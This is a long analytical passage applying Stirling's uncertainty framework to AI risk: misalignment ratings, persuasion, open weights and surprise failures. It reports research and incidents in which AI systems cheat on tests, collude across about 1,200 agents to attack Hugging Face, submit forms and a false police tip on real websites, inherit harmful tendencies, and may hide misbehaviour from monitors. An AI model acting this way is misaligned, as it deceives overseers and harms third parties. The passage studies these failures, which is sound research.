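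Readers could turn these phrases into very different numbers. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that such misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 70% chance that people prevent the catastrophe it would otherwise cause, the chance of misalignment leading to catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. If the phrases mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%, which is fifteen times higher. Both readings are reasonable, but neither result is Anthropic's estimate.

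Much of the argument also depends on the first claim, because finding no hidden misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little of it only if models are bad at hiding it. Suppose three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if there is also a 5% chance that the model can hide its behaviour well enough to defeat all three at once, the total rises to about 5.1%, nearly all of it from the safeguards' shared assumption that the model cannot do this.

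Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. It notes, among other limitations, that models' covert capabilities may be stronger and test awareness more common than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. It also accepts that the evidence could still support a rating of "very low".

METR (2026), an outside reviewer of the case for Opus 4.6, agreed with the rating but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is evidence about ordinary use, but a rare catastrophe might not appear within weeks.

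METR's review of the August rating was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication, but the reviewers say it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

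Critics can accept the rating without finding the method convincing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such assessments "a function of vibes", but says they mostly lead to good decisions and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low.

Calling the danger "low" is more honest than giving a figure such as 0.37%, but the company could be more useful by also explaining what depends on its main assumption. An adviser following Stirling might write that the danger is very low if models cannot hide misbehaviour from monitors, but that the tests provide little reassurance if models can. The people deciding on a release would then know which claim most needed checking.

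### Choosing without a probability

An invented company has an AI agent that could run its computer systems. It can let the agent work freely, require human approval for important actions, or hold the agent back for a year. It does not know whether the agent will follow instructions, misbehave openly or misbehave covertly. These are its gains and losses in millions of pounds:

| Policy | Follows instructions | Misbehaves openly | Misbehaves covertly | Largest regret |
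|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work freely | 100 | −50 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Require approval | 70 | 40 | −60 | 60 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin and minimax regret, two of the rules from the flood wall case, give different answers here. Maximin, which guards against the worst outcome, favours holding the agent back because the worst result is then zero. Minimax regret favours requiring approval, because that falls short of the best choice by at most £60 million. Holding back an agent that would have followed instructions falls short by £100 million. Neither rule favours letting the agent work freely.

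Interval analysis can use the company's rough knowledge. Suppose its advisers put the chance of open misbehaviour at 5% but can only place the chance of covert misbehaviour between 0.1% and 20%. Working freely has the highest expected gain if the chance of covert misbehaviour is below about 2.5%, and requiring approval has the highest from there up to about 53%. The advisers' whole range is below 53%, so holding back never has the highest expected gain. The company can drop that option and concentrate on whether the chance of covert misbehaviour is above or below 2.5%.

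These rules have weaknesses that matter for loss of control. Maximin depends heavily on what people include in the table. If the company holds back but a careless rival runs a similar agent, covert misbehaviour by that agent might still cost the company £80 million. The worst case for holding back would then be worse than the worst case for requiring approval, so maximin would favour approval.

Minimax regret can favour a different policy when a new option is added, even if the company does not choose the new option. Suppose the company could also study the agent without using it. This would cost £20 million if the agent follows instructions or misbehaves openly. If the agent misbehaves covertly, the company would discover this through the study and make a net gain of £100 million. The largest regret is now £160 million from requiring approval, £120 million from studying the agent, and £100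 million from holding back. The company would switch from requiring approval to holding back, even though neither policy has changed.

The rules have a more serious problem when extinction is possible. If both ways of using the agent could lead to extinction and holding it back could not, both rules recommend holding it back, however unlikely extinction is. Cautious people may welcome this because extinction is irreversible. But someone could imagine a route from almost any powerful technology to extinction, and the rules would then forbid nearly all such technology. People therefore need at least a rough judgement of which outcomes are plausible enough to include, which requires thinking about likelihood.

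Planners can also use scenarios, working through a sudden escape and a gradual handover separately to find policies that help in both. Requiring human approval might stop an agent from copying itself, but it would do little in the gradual scenario if people had become used to approving everything. A company that also keeps enough trained staff to run its systems without AI has some protection in either case.

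### Other places on the chart

Some people would treat loss of control as ordinary risk. Chin maps catastrophic AI dangers step by step from hazard to harm, and engineers can try to estimate a probability for each step. Anthropic's August argument also starts from expected harm and breaks it into parts. This approach is useful because it shows which safeguards matter most and because developers can measure some of the early steps.

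To justify moving the whole hazard into the risk cell, we would need evidence about how models behave when they do not suspect a test and how often serious incidents become irreversible. Breaking the danger into steps does not provide that evidence, and neither do personal estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

Others would object that even the outcomes are too poorly defined for the uncertainty cell. Chin uses "catastrophic" for harms such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Grey and Segerie use it for harms that affect about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. Two assessors could therefore both give a catastrophe a 1% chance while meaning events that differ in size by a factor of about a hundred.

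The list of routes may also be incomplete. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's August report is that its "threat modeling is sufficient". This amounts to saying that the company has not missed an important route, which no test can establish. AISI found more than twenty ways human oversight of AI could weaken, and warned that some of the loss could go unnoticed.

This objection applies more to some routes than to others. An AI system copying itself to outside computers and resisting shutdown is a clear enough outcome that people can discuss its probability, even if they cannot agree on one, so it belongs under uncertainty. The possibility of routes that nobody has listed belongs under ignorance.

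Gradual loss of control is harder to classify. Suppose a government follows an AI system's advice on nearly every budget decision, can legally overrule it, and hardly ever does. Some people would say the government had lost control, while others would call it sensible delegation. They could agree on every fact about how the budget was made and still disagree, so at least this part of the hazard belongs under ambiguity.

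## Contested harms: when people disagree about what counts

Several other AI hazards meet Stirling's test for ambiguity because people would still disagree about them after the harm had happened, as they would about the government that hardly ever overrules its AI adviser. Some of the disputed effects are already here.

Two people arguing about AI and jobs may disagree only about how many jobs will be lost, which is uncertainty. If they would keep arguing after seeing the final count, because one thinks work gives life meaning and the other thinks most of it is a burden, their dispute also involves ambiguity.

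### Persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with the model for at least five turns, while others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden aim. In one version they also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants rated their belief again and chose whether to back it with a commitment in principle and with money.

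The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative techniques more often did not reliably make it more successful. Results also differed between topics and countries.

These experiments show whether people changed their minds, but not whether the change was harmful. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process, when someone bypasses a person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, when the person ends up worse off. For example, a chatbot might use invented statistics to frighten a man into giving up smoking. People who judge only by outcomes would say it helped him, while people who care about process would say it wronged him, and his full medical record would not settle the disagreement. The EU's AI Act leans towards outcomes, since it bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

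People also disagree about honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues treat appeals to reason and evidence as more benign, citing experiments in which AI persuaded voters with relevant facts. People who care most about individual autonomy could welcome this because it leaves voters better informed, while those who care most about democracy could object to a single company's model making the same case to fifty million voters, even if every sentence were true.

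Part of this dispute is factual, and one finding should trouble both sides. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 77,000 people in the UK and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

### Company, skill and power

Emotional reliance on chatbots raises a similar problem. In a four-week trial of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not control how much people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

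A better trial could settle the question of cause, but people would still judge some cases differently. For example, a widower might talk to a chatbot every evening, feel happier and stop going to his bridge club. One daughter might be pleased because he is content and can choose his own company. The other might think that friendship requires someone who needs something from him in return, and that he has lost this without noticing.

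People may disagree about whether losing a skill matters if a machine makes up for the loss. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found these growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain some of the drop.

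A hospital manager might not mind the drop if AI is always available, just as few passengers mind that ships' officers rarely use a sextant. A senior doctor might reply that a profession that can't check its machines has lost something valuable. They may also disagree about how often the system will fail, but that disagreement falls under uncertainty. People disagree about job losses in the same way. An economist may see no lasting loss if displaced workers find equally well-paid jobs, while someone who trained for ten years may feel they have lost a vocation that a salary can't replace.

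Ownership of AI supercomputers is a partial indicator of how concentrated power is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and that about three quarters of the total was in the United States. An American security official might find this reassuring, because a few large companies at home are easier to supervise than thousands of laboratories abroad. A minister in a country without AI supercomputers might see dependence on foreign companies that can change their terms at any time. Some political philosophers would side with the minister even if the companies always behaved well, because they regard being at someone else's mercy as a harm in itself.

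### How three institutions treat manipulation

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU have reached different decisions about manipulation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, its original plan for handling severe dangers, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The highest level of persuasion risk was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

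OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. It said that persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion. According to The Decoder, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion looks weakest on the last criterion, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

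Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework, and the April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps it. A model meets the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory. It also argues against very costly security for such models, because the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Much the same considerations could keep persuasion off OpenAI's list.

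The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. A template that METR (2025) wrote for company frameworks does too, and it also names cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

OpenAI now lists manipulation too, in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the EU code and Californian law. The document sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other dangers but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The older framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious dangers, and *Path to Astra* (September 2026) still applied it to the Astra model. The revisions OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*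 (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security.

Evidence explains little of the difference between the two companies. Both describe research on manipulation as immature, and neither bases its decision on a measurement that the other disputes. Google DeepMind may have relied partly on unpublished results. It told Axios in September 2025 that it had developed new tests, but the full study did not appear until March 2026.

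Differences over what a safety framework should cover explain more of the disagreement. OpenAI's criteria reserve its main framework for fast or irreversible dangers, while Google DeepMind's framework leaves room for a slower danger. METR's template counts large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. These are choices about what to protect, and OpenAI's second document suggests that legal duties also matter.

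OpenAI's preference for monitoring rests partly on an empirical claim, which researchers could test by comparing what each method catches. But Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that even if society has to do much of the work of resisting persuasion, the company must still do its part. He is right that the need for a public response is a poor reason to stop measuring the danger.

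### Compared with what?

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Once a company publishes them, anyone can download the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot withdraw them. Supporters of open release value the freedom to study and adapt a model without asking permission, and see it as a remedy for concentrated power. Opponents are more concerned that the release is permanent.

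The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. To an opponent of open release, this means a dangerous ability could be impossible to withdraw three months after it first appears. A supporter could reply that an open model adds little to what paying customers can already do.

The supporter is talking about marginal risk (what the release adds), whereas absolute risk is the total. For example, if criminals already use open models in 100,000 frauds a year and a new model would raise this to 105,000, its marginal contribution is 5,000 but the public faces 105,000. If the company sold access with safeguards instead, the total might be 101,000. Stirling's questions for regulators, which can produce different verdicts on the same GM crop, do the same for open release:

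| Question | Verdict on open release |
|---|---|
| What is best? | It depends on whether the benefits are worth 5,000 more frauds |
| What is safest? | Keep the model private |
| Is this safe? | No |
| Is this tolerable? | It depends on how much fraud people will put up with |
| Is this worse than what we have now? | Yes, by 5% |

Stirling notes that regulators routinely ask the last question. It is the easiest test for a new product to pass, because the baseline changes with each release. If ten companies in turn each raise the number of frauds by 5%, the total rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single release looks much worse than the one before.

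A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in making biological or chemical weapons with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's thresholds use a world without generative AI as the baseline. But when Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. It reasons that its own release probably adds little danger if those models are as capable and have few safeguards.

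This reasoning is sound for one company, since holding back the model in the example would prevent at most 5,000 frauds. But if every company reasons this way, nobody is responsible for the total. A regulator who sets rules for all of them should therefore also consider absolute risk.

### Harms that never become an incident

A definition of catastrophe can also exclude some harms before anyone assesses them. The definition in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers other severe harms too, but gives no figures for them.

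An AI failure that killed 51 people in one afternoon would exceed the limit. A chatbot that contributed to one death a week, each in a different town, would be linked to 52 deaths in a year without reaching it. Likewise, a model that cost 100 million people $20 each would do $2 billion of damage without any single incident reaching $1 billion.

Focusing on single incidents makes sense because investigators can trace their causes more easily and companies know when their duties begin. Slow harms also leave time to change course if someone is tracking how they add up.

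The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that slow harms could themselves end in catastrophe. A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that destroys humanity or its future. In an accumulative risk, manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions and make one another worse. Eventually a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

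Kasirzadeh's case that accumulating harms could lead to collapse rests on a constructed scenario. Societies also repair themselves, and nobody has shown that these harms would build up faster than people could deal with them. The probability of such a collapse therefore belongs under uncertainty. But someone who values public trust for its own sake would count its loss as a harm even if no collapse followed, and that part of the dispute belongs under ambiguity.

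### Whose catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the most influential definitions of existential risk carry one group's values. They trace these definitions to three beliefs:

- Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who will ever live.
- Transhumanism sees value in people becoming something more than human.
- Strong longtermism gives the far future priority over the present in at least some decisions.

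The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction by nuclear war, and they doubt that most people would agree with that classification.

They also object to definitions that leave the values unspecified, such as Toby Ord's "destruction of humanity's long-term potential". People need some idea of what that potential is before they can say what threatens it.

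The evidence that these values are unusual is indirect. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a broad group that includes utilitarians, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measured what future the public wants. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view can still be correct.

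Defenders of the field can reply that extinction is bad on nearly every view, and Cremer and Kemp largely grant this. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. People who reject longtermism therefore have strong reasons to prevent an AI takeover that would kill everyone.

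This agreement is less useful when prevention competes with other goals. A government might have to choose between reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million and saving 100,000 people for certain. If it counts only the 8 billion people alive today, the first option saves 8,000 lives on average, so the second is better. If it also counts 10¹⁶ future people, a low estimate that Cremer and Kemp quote, the first option saves 10 billion lives on average and is better. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can therefore still disagree about which policy to choose.

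Cremer and Kemp suggest studying the likelihood of extinction separately from how bad it would be. People with different values could then use the same research on likelihood, though the government would still have to decide how much future people count.

### Two weightings of the same harms

The same kind of reversal can happen with less extreme harms. Suppose a government is choosing a release policy for a powerful model. Its advisers agree on how to score each policy from 0 to 100 (higher is worse) for its effects on crime, concentration of power and lost jobs. A police chief gives crime 60% of the weight and the other two harms 20% each, while a civil liberties campaigner gives concentration of power 60% and the other two 20% each.

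| | Open weights now | Restricted access | Open weights after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Concentration of power | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Lost jobs | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| **Police chief's total** | 46 | 32 | 31 |
| **Campaigner's total** | 26 | 52 | 31 |

The police chief prefers restricted access to open weights, and the campaigner prefers the reverse. Better data on crime would not settle this, because they already agree on the policies' scores. If the weight on lost jobs stays at 20%, the ranking of these two policies reverses when the weight on crime passes 46%.

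Multicriteria mapping would record both rankings. Arrow's theorem is a reason to doubt that a formula could merge them fairly in every case, but laying out the scores can still help. Waiting a year is the police chief's first choice and the campaigner's second, so the government could discuss it as a compromise.

### What happened when people deliberated

Researchers and companies have tried several ways of letting the public discuss such trade-offs. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) ran two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or less accurate but able to explain its decisions. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanation at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice.

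The juries were small, but the same people weighed the same two qualities differently depending on what the system was for, which shows why a general ranking of harms can mislead.

In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Most participants accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew what they were talking to. This finding is relevant to emotional reliance but does not settle the widower's case, since he knows he is talking to a machine. Meta also had a commercial interest in the subject.

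Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used the public's answers to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that about 1,000 Americans were asked to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and that they cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public's rules performed about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

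The voters also fell into two groups, which agreed on most statements but split on others, such as whether a chatbot should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. Anthropic left out statements that lacked support across both groups. This was a practical way to get one set of rules, but it removed the disagreements that a study of ambiguity most needs to record. To follow Stirling's approach, Anthropic could have published two sets of rules, with each group's reasons for wanting its own.

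## Failures nobody foresaw

Stirling's ignorance cell is for cases where the list of possible outcomes leaves something out, which is a different problem from disagreement about the probabilities of the outcomes listed. Nobody can name the missing outcome in advance, so most of the evidence about ignorance comes from past surprises. Each one needs checking, because institutions often call a failure unforeseeable when somebody outside them had foreseen it.

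### Ozone and BSE

Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in the 1930s because the gases did not burn, poison people or react readily with other substances. Because they were so inert, they drifted unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light broke them up and released chlorine that destroys ozone. Toxicity tests could not have revealed this damage because they check whether a gas harms people who breathe it.

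In 1974, two university chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone, though no regulator had asked them to look. They did not foresee the full danger. Models predicted a slow thinning of ozone around the world, but in 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of its stations had fallen by roughly a third. The models had left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

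BSE fits the ignorance cell less neatly. Before vets identified the disease in 1986, farmers and officials had not expected that feeding cattle remains to cattle would cause a new brain disease. But in 1989 a British government working party considered whether BSE could harm people. It judged this most unlikely, and added that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. The working party had therefore recognised the possibility of human disease but misjudged its probability.

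Outsiders such as the microbiologist Richard Lacey gave stronger warnings, and in 1996 the government accepted that BSE had probably infected people. Lacey was right that BSE endangered people, but he feared that Britain could lose a generation, and fewer than 200 people there have died of it. Stirling's histories are a good reason to listen to people outside the official assessment, but they don't show how to tell which of them are right.

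For AI failures, it therefore helps to ask whether anyone had described that kind of failure before and whether developers were looking for it.

### Training with unexpected effects

The best candidate for a real surprise is a laboratory result. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code containing security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none.

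In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. The trained model stayed well behaved on other topics, so the flawed code alone had not caused the earlier misbehavior. The model in the original experiment seemed to have learned something broader from writing flawed code for people who had not asked for it.

Betley and colleagues found this by accident. Before publishing, they mixed the real result into a list of possible ones and asked other researchers to rate how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real one as highly surprising. The nearest earlier work, by Denison and colleagues in 2024, had shown that a model trained to exploit easy flaws in its tasks might go on to exploit harder ones. It is easier to expect cheating to lead to more cheating than to expect bad code to lead to contempt for humanity, so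 the surprise was about the kind of failure.

The effect did not stay unforeseen for long. Researchers knew what to look for by November 2025, when Anthropic published a study of a model trained in the company's real coding environments. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that the model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. Researchers can now ask how probable the effect is in ordinary training.

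A second finding from 2025 departed less from earlier work. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. After training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in 60% of its answers, up from 12%. A teacher with harmful tendencies also passed those on, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

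The effect mostly disappeared when the student and teacher came from different base models, and the mathematics suggests why. Suppose both start from the same internal settings, and the teacher's special training has changed those settings by a small amount d. On any input, the two models' outputs now differ by about Jd, where J is a table showing how much each setting affects the output. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's settings by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between that change and the teacher's own is

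d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or stays neutral, whatever the input is about. The proof covers only small training steps, but it holds even if the numbers have nothing to do with owls.

Researchers had known since at least 2015 that a model trained to imitate another can learn more than the other model's explicit answers contain. They had not expected this to happen when the training data was filtered lists of numbers. A developer who read every line would have found nothing to remove.

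### Agents that worked together

The largest incident of 2026 began with a cybersecurity benchmark, in which AI agents try to exploit known flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, each meant to work alone. Some were accidentally given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, many of them about how to cheat. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

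The agents also divided up the work. One of them sent out hundreds of assignments, and some risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the others. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, they had a cheat that worked on any task within four hours. They kept going because they believed the automated scorer would check how they got their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

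AI developers and researchers had already identified much of this as a hazard. OpenAI's September 2024 report on its o1 model described an agent that, when given a broken cybersecurity task, got the answer from the surrounding test system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) had warned of collusion between AI agents, and OpenAI's safety framework listed "undermining safeguards" as an area for research. Still, people seem to have been surprised that this kind of failure came so soon and involved hundreds of agents, some of which took risks for the group.

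Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, on real websites, Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data meant only for people with a pass or a paid account. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

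In one case, someone set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and on 18 July the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

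Whether this counts as a surprise depends on how specifically people describe the outcomes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) had discussed unwanted side effects and unsafe exploration, and most developers would have listed "an agent changes something it should not", but probably not "an agent gives false evidence in a murder case". A broad description is good enough when one precaution covers everything under it. Here, a rule against submitting forms on real websites would have prevented the false evidence without anyone having to predict the murder case.

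The last of these failures appeared in an experiment designed to find it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. The agents could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of those who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

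Vaid cites three studies from earlier in 2026 that had also found cheating spreading between agents, and bases the main prediction on research into how people follow a group, so this kind of failure was no surprise by November. The results still matter to anyone who tests agents one at a time. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If that cheat passes and the others see it, nearly the whole team may follow.

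Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, while on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. These were all programming tasks with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Only emergent misalignment looks like a new kind of failure. The other cases had been described in print, at least roughly, before they happened or before anyone measured them. Five public cases cannot show how common surprises are, and in a literature this large it is easy to find a forerunner for almost anything in hindsight. But the cases suggest that developers could have been less surprised if they had worked through what others had already imagined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*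 reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this routinely. The proposal is based on an exercise the US government runs for terrorism insurance. Officials write a detailed account of an attack that has never happened, such as a bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay.

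The method sorts possible catastrophes into events people have observed, events they have imagined but not seen, and events nobody has imagined. Events can move only towards the observed group. Each round of the method has the same steps:

1. A team of writers produces one detailed scenario, with named actors, a place and a sequence of events. It should include a turning point at which someone could have prevented the disaster.
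2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the scenario is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also watch for real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The organisers combine the figures for observed and imagined events into one estimate of risk.
5. They publish the scenario and the estimate, and the writers start on another.

The writers and underwriters work separately so that a story is not rated as likely just because it is gripping. The writers can describe the end of the world, and the underwriters can still say that it will almost certainly not happen that way. This protects against both panic and complacency if the underwriters do not share the writers' fears.

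The arithmetic comes from insurance. Let N(t) be the number of catastrophes in t years and Z₁, Z₂ and so on the loss from each. The total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Both the number of events and the size of each loss are random. If events arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ × t. An insurer of hospitals that use AI might have these invented figures:

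| Event | Group | Rate per year (λ) | Average loss (ξ) | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system goes down | Observed | 0.5 | £20 million | £10 million |
| One fault spreads to every hospital | Imagined | 0.02 | £1,000 million | £20 million |

An insurer who relies only on past claims expects to pay £10 million a year, and one who also includes the imagined event expects to pay £30 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for nobody being completely blind to what has not happened yet. If news or conversation leads the first insurer to include a share π of the event's expected annual cost, λ × ξ, the estimate is still too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. Here λ × ξ is £20 million, so with π at 25% the gap is £15 million.

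Including the imagined event increases the estimated variation in yearly losses even more. If every event costs exactly its average, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about £14 million for the outages alone and £142 million with the imagined event included. An insurer that planned for the smaller figure could go bankrupt if the imagined event happened.

These gains are partly built into the definitions. Carpenter and colleagues measure the first insurer's error against the speculators' estimate, not against the truth. They allow for mistakes by the underwriters but assume that these average out to zero. Underwriters pricing an event that has never happened have no past claims to check their estimates against, so they could all err in the same direction. If the spreading fault would happen once in 500 years, its expected cost is £2 million a year, and the estimate of £30 million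 is further from the truth than the £10 million it replaced.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the method also leaves out slow harms by design and treats catastrophes as independent, even though a newly discovered weakness could set off several attacks in a row. They add that some scenarios should stay private, because attackers might learn from published ones and a misaligned AI system might prefer harms that people had not described.

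The turning points may be the most valuable product. A story in which hundreds of agents with impossible tasks find one another would have been useful to OpenAI in 2025 even if the underwriters had badly misjudged its probability, because it would have prompted someone to check whether the agents could communicate.

Speculation can't cover an event that nobody imagines, however many rounds people hold. Carpenter and colleagues leave such events out of their comparison of two insurers because both miss them equally, but they warn that people who speculate regularly may come to believe they have covered everything. Under their stopping rule, organisers continue while another round is worth more than the resources it uses, but the value of that round depends on a scenario nobody has thought of yet.

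### Estimating how much is missing

Statisticians do have a way to estimate how much a list has missed. Alan Turing devised it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If people have made N observations, and n₁ types have appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ n₁ ÷ N

We can see why by picking one observation at random and treating it as if it had not happened yet. It is new only if no other observation is of its type, which is true of a share n₁ ÷ N of the observations.

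Suppose a company has 200 reports of an AI agent misbehaving. Twelve types of failure appear once each, and the other 188 reports fall into 15 types that each appear more than once. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new type of failure is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%, so about three of the next 50 reports should describe something new. If every type had appeared more than once, the estimate would be close to zero, and the company would have good reason to think its list of failure types was nearly complete for that agent.

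This method works well when the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Marcel Böhme, a software researcher, has used it to estimate how likely further automated testing is to make a program do something new. It could work for one AI model doing one kind of work. But the assumption of a single source no longer holds when a company replaces that model with a more capable one, which can fail in ways that could not have appeared in the first 200 reports.

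The estimate also assumes that observations are independent. Suppose the company adds an attack by 700 cooperating agents to its 200 reports. If it counts the attack as one event of a new type, the estimate becomes 13 ÷ 201, or 6.5%. If it counts each agent as a separate report, the estimate becomes 12 ÷ 900, or 1.3%. The company's list would then appear more complete only because a single incident was large.

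Someone also has to decide what counts as a type. The Philadelphia tip could count as one more unwanted side effect or as the first of its kind. Even a sound estimate doesn't measure severity. The 6% might all be harmless oddities, while a much smaller share could include a catastrophe.

### Preparing for surprises

Stirling's methods for dealing with ignorance (monitoring, reversibility, flexibility and diversity) do not require knowing what will go wrong. AI developers have begun to use some of them.

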